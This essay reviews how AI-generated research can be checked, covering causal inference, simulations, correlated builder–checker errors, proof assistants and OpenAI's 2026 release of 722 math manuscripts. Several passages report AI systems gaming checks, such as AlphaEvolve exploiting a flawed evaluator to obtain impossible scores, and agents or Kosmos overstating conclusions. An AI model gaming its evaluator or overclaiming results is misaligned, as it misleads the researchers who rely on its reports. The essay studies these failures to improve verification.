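The table confirms the second assumption, but it contains no information about the third. Suppose some patients were frail and others fit, the hospital did not record which, and doctors preferred to give the drug to fit patients. The same 1,000 patients could then divide as follows:

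| Group | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, fit | 96 of 96 (100%) | 336 of 336 (100%) |
| Mild, frail | 12 of 24 (50%) | 72 of 144 (50%) |
| Severe, fit | 144 of 192 (75%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Severe, frail | 32 of 128 (25%) | 16 of 64 (25%) |

In this version the drug does nothing. Combining the fit and frail patients gives the first table, so the formula still gives 11 points. The theorem remains true because it applies only when the third assumption holds, and here that assumption fails. No program could detect the error from the first table, since that table fits both a useful drug and a useless one.

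Researchers can record frailty and apply the formula to four strata, which gives the correct answer of zero unless yet another cause is missing. They can assign the drug by lottery, so that fit and frail patients are equally likely to receive it. Or they can drop the third assumption and accept a much less precise answer. Causalean includes a formal version of the economist Charles Manski's bounds, which allow for every possible value of the unobserved outcomes. Here they place the effect between −59 and +41 points. That range is less likely to be wrong than "11 points", but it is too wide to show whether a doctor should prescribe the drug.

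CausalSmith's theorem is about a different kind of error. When there are many strata, some contain very few patients, and their recovery rates are mostly noise. The theorem gives the smallest average squared error that any method can guarantee, up to a constant factor, for n patients and d strata:

1/n + (d / (n log n))².

With 1,000 patients and ignoring constants, the second term is negligible for two strata but about 20 times the first for 1,000 strata. CausalSmith found a method that reaches this limit. It uses half of the data to separate strata with many patients from those with few, then applies ordinary recovery rates to the strata with many patients and a polynomial approximation to the rest. Under the theorem's assumptions, the error shrinks as more patients join the study. In the example with hidden frailty, more patients would make the estimate more precise but would not correct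 the wrong answer of 11 points.

The theorem also includes, as an explicit hypothesis, a published paper's result that no method can beat the limit. Lean did not check this result, only that CausalSmith's method reaches the limit. Somebody could remove the hypothesis by formalising the paper's proof, but no proof can establish that a hospital has recorded every relevant cause.

Theorems about what happens when an assumption is partly wrong would be especially useful to doctors in this position. CausalSmith used 51 runs to try to relax assumptions, and none produced an accepted result. In 29 of them, the mathematics was sound but the system rated the result as not new enough.

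### Equations, simulations and physical objects

Although physics and chemistry state many of their claims as equations, Cornelio and colleagues conclude that methods based on Lean cannot be applied broadly to scientific discovery. They point out that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms, and that quantum mechanics and gravity are not even consistent with each other.

Researchers can still choose the laws of one theory as axioms and derive their consequences. AI-Descartes, which Cornelio helped develop, generates formulas from data and uses a theorem prover to check them against known theory. A formula that passes is better supported than one that only fits the data, but this approach has so far worked only for specific problems in the physical sciences. Any error in the theory also carries over to what is proved from it. For example, a proof assistant could confirm that, under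 the ideal gas law, one mole of carbon dioxide in half a litre at 300 kelvin has a pressure of about 49 atmospheres. The van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size of molecules and the attraction between them, gives about 39 and is closer to the real gas.

Units are another weak point, because a theorem about bare numbers holds for both pounds and newtons. Cornelio and colleagues recount that NASA lost its $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because thruster data in pound-based units were read as newton-based ones. A formal model that attached a unit to every quantity could reject such a mismatch, but only if the data were entered with the correct units.

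Most equations in physics are too hard to solve exactly, so researchers divide space and time into small steps and compute an approximate solution. The approximation adds an error that a proof about the equation does not cover. Convergence tests measure this error by repeating the calculation with smaller steps. *A Reproducible Demonstration of AI-Assisted Scientific Workflow on Canonical Benchmarks* (Fung, 2026) reports such tests on AI-written code for problems with known answers. One was the quantum harmonic oscillator, a particle held by a spring-like force, whose energy levels are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on. With steps of about 0.013, the largest error in the first six levels was 0.00034. The errors shrank with the square of the step size, as theory predicts, so halving the step divides the error by four.

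This is strong evidence that the code solves the equation, but no evidence that the equation, or the numbers in it, describe a particular object. Another of Fung's problems, the heat equation, is an example. For a simple temperature profile along a rod of length 1, the temperature at time t is the starting value times exp(−π²Dt), where D measures how fast the material conducts heat. With D = 1, 37.3% of the starting temperature remains at t = 0.1. If the real rod has D = 1.1, only 33.8% remains. Smaller steps will bring the simulation closer to 37.3%, and only a measurement of the rod can show that this figure is wrong. Fung leaves open how well the AI-assisted approach works on experimental data that the model fits badly.

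### From results to conclusions

Even when the data and the model are adequate, authors can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct result. An evaluation of Kosmos, an AI research system from Edison Scientific, measured the step from result to conclusion separately. Given a dataset and a broad question, Kosmos alternates between data analysis and literature searches for up to 12 hours. Every statement in its reports cites either a code notebook or a publication.

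Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked experts to check them. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They ran their own analysis or searched the literature themselves, which is a stricter test than a re-run. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages:

| Basis of the statement | Accurate | Share |
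|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos's interpretations, which combine results with the literature, were the least reliable. The evaluation covered only 19, so their true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The developers also chose the reports and ran the evaluation. Still, the low figure fits independent evaluators' comment that Kosmos tends to make excessively strong claims. The developers suspect that it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

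For example, Kosmos reanalysed another group's measurements of cooled mouse brains, and its estimates for the 15 main substances agreed almost perfectly with that group's. It concluded that the cold brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and it ruled out that they were making new ones. But the data showed only the amounts present at one moment, not how fast the brains were producing them. Mitchener and colleagues therefore do not consider the claim about new production definitive, although they found no fault in the calculation.

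They also tested whether one result carried over to new data. Kosmos had found that a family of genes that maintain the cell membrane becomes less active in certain vulnerable neurons as mice age. An independent dataset showed the same trend, but the changes were smaller. That dataset came from a different measurement technique, which may explain part of the difference. Re-running Kosmos's notebook could not have shown that the size of the effect was uncertain.

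An AI system that starts from a question instead of a dataset has even more room for poor judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 in model credit and additional computing credit. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

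The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed all of the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised unprincipled choices of data and experiments, and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. The agents proposed ideas close to the original authors' ideas, but tested them on small hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the lack of an effect as a finding.

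A small test that finds no effect is weak evidence that the effect is absent. If a method raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, a comparison with 50 cases on each side will miss the improvement about five times in six at the usual 5% significance level. A comparison with 1,000 cases on each side will almost always detect it.

The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments, even though they finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

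Two papers are too few for a general estimate. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment for one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and software probably does not explain the failures. They plan further tests with more papers and newer models.

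## When the same system writes both the claim and the check

An AI research system often writes a claim, the code that tests it and the review of both. Ding and colleagues examined nine systems that use the results of their own checks to decide what to do next. In seven, the check was only a mechanical re-run, and the developers of an eighth claimed a stronger check without outside confirmation. The ninth system had an externally validated check, but that system predates research agents based on language models.

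Having the same system write both the claim and the check creates two problems. The first is *shared error*, where the builder (the system that produces a result) and the checker misread a claim in the same way and agree on a wrong answer. The second is *search pressure*. When a builder tries many candidates against a fixed check, one may pass for the wrong reason, even if the builder and the checker have nothing in common.

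### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose a builder and a checker each misread 10% of 1,000 claims. If their errors are independent, their misreadings overlap on about 1% of the claims. If the checker misreads half of the claims that the builder misread, the overlap is 5%. The table assumes that two misreadings of the same claim always match.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
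| Only one right | 180 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong share of the claims on which they agree | 1.2% | 5.6% |

With shared errors, the two agree more often (on 900 claims instead of 820), so the results look more reliable, but five times as many errors go unnoticed.

Repeating the check helps less when some errors are more likely than others to pass it. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) proposes a model in which each error has its own probability of getting past the checker. Suppose the builder makes 100 errors, and the checker always accepts 40 of them and accepts each of the other 60 one time in six. A single check then lets through 40 + 60/6, or 50 errors on average. Five checks let through 40 + 60/6⁵, or just over 40. If every error had the same 50% chance of passing each time, only about three would survive five checks.

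### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. To make critical software more reliable, some proposed having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. The method works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

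Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, with instructions not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. To qualify, it had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million new inputs and compared the results with those of another program they had already tested extensively.

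Six programs never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99% of the inputs. If programs fail independently, the chance that two or more fail on the same input is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the chance that none fails and P₁ the chance that exactly one does. From the programs' failure rates, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that two or more programs should have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

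Four students had made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. To six decimal places, the cosines of 0.0001 and 0.0002 radians are both 1.000000, although one angle is twice the other. Knight and Leveson thought such faults came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge, not from ambiguities in the specification. Programs from both universities shared faults, so separating the teams had not prevented shared mistakes. The experiment covered only one small program, and Knight and Leveson did not claim the result would hold for others.

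In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent.

The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 1, while the circle through all three has a radius of 5.05. Programs that different agents wrote in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

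Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one program caused more than half of all failures, and the average for the other 47 was about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that program. If two of the three programs shared a mistake, that mistake became the group's answer, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

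### Correlated errors between language models

Language models share much of their training text, and they share errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for whether the models came from the same company.

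Random choice is a low baseline, because one wrong option may look right to nearly everyone, including people. A mistake in the answer key would also inflate the figure, since two accurate models would agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. Even so, a second model used as the checker will tend to accept the first model's errors when they look right.

Adding more models does not necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

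Using the same model as builder and checker adds a further risk, because a model may be more likely to accept its own errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. For every model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. A model that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own. Stronger builders may make the problem worse, as *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) found that a fixed checker missed a larger share of errors when a stronger model had made them.

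Models can also repeat the same misreading when they translate a claim into a formal test. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a model 30 times to formalise a simple programming task. The program had to return the position of the last number in a list that is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such number. Only five versions were correct. Eight shared a mistake that allowed −1 even when such a number existed, so picking the most common version would have given the wrong test.

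### Searching until something passes

Trying many candidates can produce false solutions that pass a flawed check, even if the system did not write the same misunderstanding into both the claim and the check. Suppose a check wrongly passes one candidate in 1,000, and a real solution appears once in 100,000. A person who submits one candidate is unlikely to benefit from the flaw, but a system that tries 100,000 will find about 100 false solutions and one real one.

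In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) met this problem when they applied AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, to 67 mathematical problems. In AlphaEvolve, a language model writes variations of a program, and a fixed evaluator runs each one and scores the mathematical object it produces. The best programs become the starting point for the next round. The researchers found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited weaknesses in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. They called this a "cheating phenomenon", although it requires no intent to deceive.

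One weakness came from checking a condition only at selected points when it should hold everywhere. For example, an evaluator might test whether a function is positive between 0 and 1 by looking at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at all of these points but −1 halfway between them. Averaging the sampled values also gives 1, although the function's true average is 0.

The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried involved the overlap between a function and shifted copies of itself. When they let AlphaEvolve propose any function, it always eventually found a highly irregular one that received an impossibly high score by exploiting the evaluator's approximate integration. Mathematicians had already proved that the true value could not exceed 0.411, so any higher score was obviously false. But the best known example gave 0.37, so a false score of 0.38 would have looked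 like a discovery.

For related problems, the researchers allowed only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed set of intervals. The integral of such a function is a finite sum, so the check can't miss anything between sample points. With this restriction, AlphaEvolve improved several published bounds. The researchers recommend the same restriction for the first problem but do not report trying it.

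### Remedies and their costs

No single remedy deals with both problems completely:

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic or a certificate | False passes caused by rounding or sampling | Many claims have no practical exact check |
| A check written before the result is known | Changing the test to suit the result | Unexpected problems require a new version |
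| Held-out data | Choosing a result that suits only the data already seen | Fewer data for building, and each reuse weakens the test |
| A checker that sees only the claim and the final artefact | The builder's reasoning influencing the checker | The checker has to reconstruct useful context |
| Tools that rest on different grounds of trust | A weakness in one tool deciding the verdict | More translations to write and compare |

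A *certificate* is an object that makes a claim easy to check exactly. To prove that x² − 2x + 3 is always positive, a program can supply the formula (x − 1)² + 2. Anyone can multiply this out to confirm that it is the same expression. Since a square is never negative, the expression is always at least 2. The program that found the formula may be unreliable, but its errors can't make a false claim pass this check.

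Georgiev and colleagues divided the work similarly when they studied how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve searched for an arrangement with 593 balls in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record, and the evaluator added up the overlaps. Because of rounding, a total near zero did not prove that the balls fitted, so the researchers used a mathematical argument to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one.

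Exact checks are not always available. For one family of sets in three dimensions, another AI system translated a proof into Lean, but in four and five dimensions the researchers had to check the proofs by hand. Eigner and colleagues add that most results about differential equations, statistics and simulation have strong numerical evidence at best.

Checks written in advance suit many of these other claims. The statistical tool proposed by Eigner and colleagues finalizes all its Python and R code before running any of it. Where the author left a choice open, the tool follows published rules, such as using a two-sided test unless the plan says otherwise. This prevents the system from choosing the test that gives the best result, but a default can differ from what the author meant. Writing the check early also doesn't correct a misreading that its builder already shares.

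Held-out data can expose faults that earlier tests missed. One fault in Knight and Leveson's experiment caused 607 failures in a million inputs. A program with only that fault has about an 89% chance of passing 200 random tests, which explains why the fault survived until the larger trial. But the new outputs must be compared with correct answers, and if the program that supplies those answers contains the same fault, the comparison will not reveal it. As with any test set, the builder also must not change their choice after seeing the score.

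Restricting what the checker sees keeps it from treating the builder's explanation as evidence. Eigner and colleagues propose a fidelity audit in which the auditor works out independently which artefact supports each claim, then compares the result with the builder's list. This can reveal an untested claim that the builder had marked as tested. Restricting the checker's view does not remove errors that come from shared training, since the models in *Verification Mirage* favoured their own mistakes even in a fresh session.

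Tools with different grounds of trust check claims by different methods, such as formal proof, symbolic algebra or approximate numerical calculation. A symbolic calculation would show that cos(20πx) falls to −1, whatever points the numerical check used. Eigner and colleagues cite Knight and Leveson to warn that different tools may still fail together.

Dai and colleagues vary the translation instead of the tool. For each task, their program makes two artificial formal languages that differ enough that the model cannot copy the structure of one version into the other. The model translates the task into both, and the program accepts the translation only if a solver proves that the two versions mean the same thing. Compared with the best alternative, this raised the share of accepted translations that were correct by 12.0% on one set of programming tasks and 42.9% on another. The method accepts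 no translation for some tasks, and it still accepts a misreading that the model repeats in both languages.

People can measure the remaining error by examining a sample of the claims on which builder and checker agree. In the example of 1,000 claims, a sample of 100 would contain about one error if the errors were independent and five or six if they were shared. The sample should come from the builder's real output. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* warns that a checker can perform well on artificial errors and still miss those its own builder tends to make.

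### Why a sound kernel is not enough

A system can try many proofs until a proof kernel accepts one, and the failed attempts do not make the accepted proof less reliable unless the search exploits a bug like those found in 2026.

Searching over statements is different because a mistranslated statement can still compile. Eigner and colleagues mention one that compiled even though "odd" had become "prime". A *perfect number* equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does, and nobody knows whether an odd one exists. The same mistake would turn the conjecture that no odd number is perfect into the claim that no prime number is perfect, which is trivial because the only smaller divisor of a prime is 1.

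Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 formal versions of the original question, 990 of them faithful and ten with this mistake. If it can't solve the real problem, it will fail on all 990 faithful versions but may prove the other ten. Only 1% of the versions are wrong, but every accepted proof is of the wrong theorem. A more reliable kernel would not help, because these proofs are valid.

The statement therefore has to be settled before the search begins, as it was for the Riemann hypothesis and the test on unsolved Erdős problems. If no agreed statement exists, another AI system can write one. That system may misread the question in the same way as the builder, so someone who understands the original question should approve the statement before the search.

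## How the checks fit into the review of AI-generated research

A paper often makes several kinds of claim, and each kind needs its own check. Suppose an AI research system writes a paper about a program that recognises diseased leaves in photographs. The paper proves a theorem about the program, reports a benchmark score, estimates the program's effect on farms and describes the work as new.

### One paper with four claims

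| Claim | Check | What a pass settles | What a person must still judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on n photographs takes at most n² steps | Lean proof of a statement fixed in advance | The formal theorem follows from the axioms | Whether the formal theorem describes the paper's training method |
| The program is 81.4% accurate, 0.6 points above the baseline | Re-runs with several seeds, and a search of the logs | The code gives these scores, and the gain is larger than seed noise | Whether the test photographs resemble the ones farmers take |
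| Using the program cuts crop losses by 11% | Re-run of the analysis, and a formal proof of its formula | The estimate follows from the data under the stated assumptions | Whether the farms that chose the program differed in ways nobody recorded |
| No earlier program had a limit on its training time | Search of the literature | The cited papers exist, and the search found no close match | Whether an earlier result in different words amounts to the same thing |

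A paper can pass all four checks and still mislead its readers. Its theorem may be about one training method while the code that scored 81.4% uses another, so no single program has both the guarantee and the score. The Chain-of-Evidence audit compares the code with the method section, but to catch this mismatch a reviewer would also have to compare the code with the definitions in the Lean file.

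Quick mechanical checks should usually come first. Suppose a re-run takes a reviewer one hour and 30% of papers fail it, while a careful reading takes 20 hours and 40% of papers fail it. If a failure ends the review, starting with the re-run takes an average of 15 hours per paper (1 + 0.7 × 20), while starting with the reading takes 20.6 hours (20 + 0.6 × 1).

More generally, let two checks take a and b hours, and let a share p of papers fail the first and a share q fail the second. If the failures are independent, it is quicker to begin with the first check when

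a + (1 − p)b < b + (1 − q)a,

which simplifies to a/p < b/q. A quick check that hardly any paper fails can therefore wait. If only 1% of papers failed the re-run, a/p would be 100, compared with 50 for the reading.

A proof that passes in Lean leaves less to read, at least for a mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. The main exception to checking before reading is the formal statement, which should be read and approved before the search for a proof begins.

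### What developers release for checking

Reviewers can run these checks only if developers release the necessary files. To find out how often they do, Ding and colleagues searched for work on AI research agents from 2023 to June 2026 and added a few older systems for comparison. The search found 125 distinct records, of which 35 met their definition. They coded 26 of these in full, including 24 systems that can run and two studies or position papers. One coder read the full text of each and recorded seven features, including which files were released, where people intervene and how the authors checked novelty.

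| What the developers disclosed | Systems, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| At least one point where a person intervenes | 21 (88%) |
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| How they selected the reported result | 16 (67%) |
| Seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) |
| Any method for checking novelty | 9 (38%) |

A reviewer who has only the code can often repeat an experiment but cannot tell whether the reported run was one of twenty. The 83% may also overstate how much of the code is usable, because Ding and colleagues did not test whether it runs. In the large studies of older research code, most files stopped with an error.

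Some of the other figures are less certain. A second coder independently labelled ten of the systems and agreed with the first on released files in 90% of cases, on novelty checks and result selection in 60%, and on the system's level of autonomy in 50%. The second coder read only the abstracts, which rarely mention such details, so missing information may explain part of the disagreement. Ding and colleagues advise readers to treat the rates for novelty and selection as showing a direction rather than an exact size.

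The 88% for human involvement also needs qualifying. Of the ten systems Ding and colleagues describe in more detail, eight involve people. In six of those, people only supply something at the start, such as a topic, a template or a baseline paper. In the other two, people approve individual steps.

The survey also ranks signals of whether a result is right, using eight tiers. Sound formal verifiers such as Lean are at the top, followed by executable tests and physical measurements. The bottom three tiers are human judgement, weak signals and the opinion of a language model. The ranking reflects how far to trust a signal, not how much of a paper it covers. Lean is in the top tier but cannot be used to check whether the leaf program is useful or new. For many of the questions in the last column of the first table, human judgement is the best signal available.

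### Checking whether a result is new

A proof assistant doesn't check whether a theorem is new, and a literature search can miss an earlier result that uses different terms. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, corrected him. The site marks a problem as "open" when Bloom doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5's search was useful, but it had found published solutions that Bloom had missed, not new ones.

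Partial novelty is harder to judge. Scientific American describes an August 2026 result by OpenAI's Astra model that mathematicians found less original than it first appeared. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the step "creative and at the same time elementary". A search program could have found both papers, but judging how much the new combination added required understanding the proof.

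Expert ratings of novelty also have limits. Ding and colleagues describe a study in which researchers rated an AI system's ideas as more novel than those of human experts, without knowing which ideas came from the AI. When researchers in a later study carried out ideas of both kinds, ideas with high novelty ratings did not hold up. Reviewers who rate ideas one at a time also cannot see that a thousand ideas from the same model are variations on a few templates.

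### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

All of these problems arose together in October 2026, when OpenAI released several hundred mathematical manuscripts at once. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes a much smaller set that OpenAI had published two months earlier. People prepared those manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised every argument in Lean.

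After the Navier–Stokes announcement in September, OpenAI said its unreleased model had also resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, but did not name them. Many mathematicians objected to the way AI companies were announcing results. According to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*, 25 Fields Medal winners signed a statement on 11 September saying that solving mathematical problems as benchmarks for AI was harmful to mathematics and its community.

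OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent one with nine members, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that members are unpaid and have accepted no limits on what they may say in public, apart from confidentiality. The group can advise a company but has no power over its decisions.

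AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) starts from the established norm that authors should understand their paper's argument, check it themselves and take full responsibility for it. An AI system can produce an argument that the person who wrote the prompt cannot understand, check or take responsibility for. AGMAI made recommendations for that situation but did not endorse it. It also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use.

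On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts generated by an unreleased AI model on GitHub, grouped into 372 families. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result together with supporting arguments, consequences or alternative proofs. The results came from an evaluation in which the model received about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's paid chatbot service. OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families.

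About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to the repository. A company representative told Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn papers, that about 50% of the results had appeared without full verification. The two figures may count different things, but by either figure, readers had to judge a large share of the results from the written proofs.

The number of attempts matters for those results. Suppose a system tries 4,000 problems, solves 300 of them and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the other 3,700. It will have 374 apparent solutions, of which 74, or about 20%, are wrong, because the unsolved problems far outnumber the solved ones. A Lean proof of the right statement removes this concern for an individual result. For results without such a proof, readers need to know how often the system fails and what its failures look like. The MIT mathematician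 Andrew Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve, not just their number.

### Corrections and first readings

The first errors came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

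Accounts differ on who found the sign error. In Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts. The case is a reason for reviewers to start with the papers that others depend on, since one mistake there can invalidate several results. A faithful Lean translation of the argument would have exposed the error before release.

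Press reports also differ on whether the advisory group confirmed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the group confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says it has not endorsed them. The second account fits the group's stated purpose of advising on how to release results. OpenAI followed part of that advice. It set up procedures for revisions and citations and keeps earlier versions public, but, as Engadget notes, it did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem.

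The missing prompts limit what outsiders can check about the model, not the mathematics. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. A Lean proof can't verify the single-prompt claim because it doesn't record how many prompts were used.

According to Fakti.bg, Nature called the release unprecedented in scale and reported reactions ranging from praise to complaints about the burden on researchers. Finding the relevant papers took effort because the list of abstracts ran to about 40 pages. Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean verification.

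By late November, readers had mixed opinions. Sutherland expected most results to be correct or repairable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University found some of the writing so poor that he would probably have deleted it if a stranger had emailed it to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, noticed that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. These are impressions from a small number of papers, and nobody has published an error rate for the whole collection.

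In October, OpenAI announced a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. This statement follows from the Riemann hypothesis, so it was settled in November when Lean's kernels accepted a formal proof of the hypothesis. The formal proof does not show whether OpenAI's own argument is correct, and a mathematician who wanted to reuse a step from that argument would still have to check it.

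OpenAI has also continued to announce some results with proofs and others without. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes three results announced on 26 October. The company released its model's proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a geometric problem about turning an infinitely thin needle, and its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the least time that certain computations need. It withheld a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. Five physicists were to decide what to do with that proof, and they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. Withholding it protects other readers from a long and possibly wrong proof, but until it is published they have only the company's word that the result exists.

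### The Leiden Declaration and new norms for publication

Mathematicians began drafting rules for such situations well before the October release. After a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, 16 researchers spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. It appeared on 2 June 2026 with more than 150 signatories, according to The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say ‘don't believe hype’ on AI capabilities*. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it.

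Hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration warning that AI models produce unreliable arguments that are hard to tell apart from correct proofs, which puts growing pressure on reviewers. The declaration also objects to companies announcing results in press releases or blog posts, often without a paper that others could evaluate. It recommends, among other things, that mathematicians disclose their use of AI tools. In The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*, Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, adds that errors will probably spread as new results build on faulty ones.

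Formal proof can meet part of this concern. A Lean proof makes it easy to tell a correct argument from a merely plausible one, and later results can safely build on it if its statement is right. But Lean cannot supply missing citations, which are also among the declaration's complaints, and it may worsen unequal access, another problem on the declaration's list. If journals demanded formal proofs and only the largest companies could produce them cheaply, researchers without access to those companies' models would be at a disadvantage.

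In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss changes in how their field works. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding the formal libraries. It also calls for publication formats that accommodate databases, interactive work and exposition, and for universities to change what they reward. That last change matters directly for review, because if a proof takes three hours of computing, hiring committees have less reason to count proofs and more reason to value people who explain them or find mistakes in them.

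For AI research outside mathematics, Ding and colleagues propose a checklist for reviewers. Each item lists something the authors should disclose, such as their random seeds or their rule for selecting results, along with the failure it helps detect and the minimum acceptable evidence. The checklist could make gaps easier to notice, but the authors still supply the disclosures, so a reviewer would need to check at least some of them against the logs.

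### Disagreements about proof, understanding and scale

The October release sharpened a disagreement about what should happen before people spend time on an AI-written proof. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean verification first. The case for requiring formal proof before people read a manuscript is that refereeing takes more human effort than formalising. If a referee needed 20 hours for each of the 722 manuscripts, the whole set would take 14,440 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, while the company that produced them can leave the formalising to a model, as OpenAI did with its Navier–Stokes proof.

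A strict rule would favour subjects whose definitions are already in Mathlib, and hold back correct proofs in subjects that nobody has formalised. It could also make readers too confident in the written paper, as the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof show. OpenAI has replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem could still be true, but the written proof would remain unchecked. Buzzard told a meeting at the Royal Society that the AI companies were doing only part of the job.

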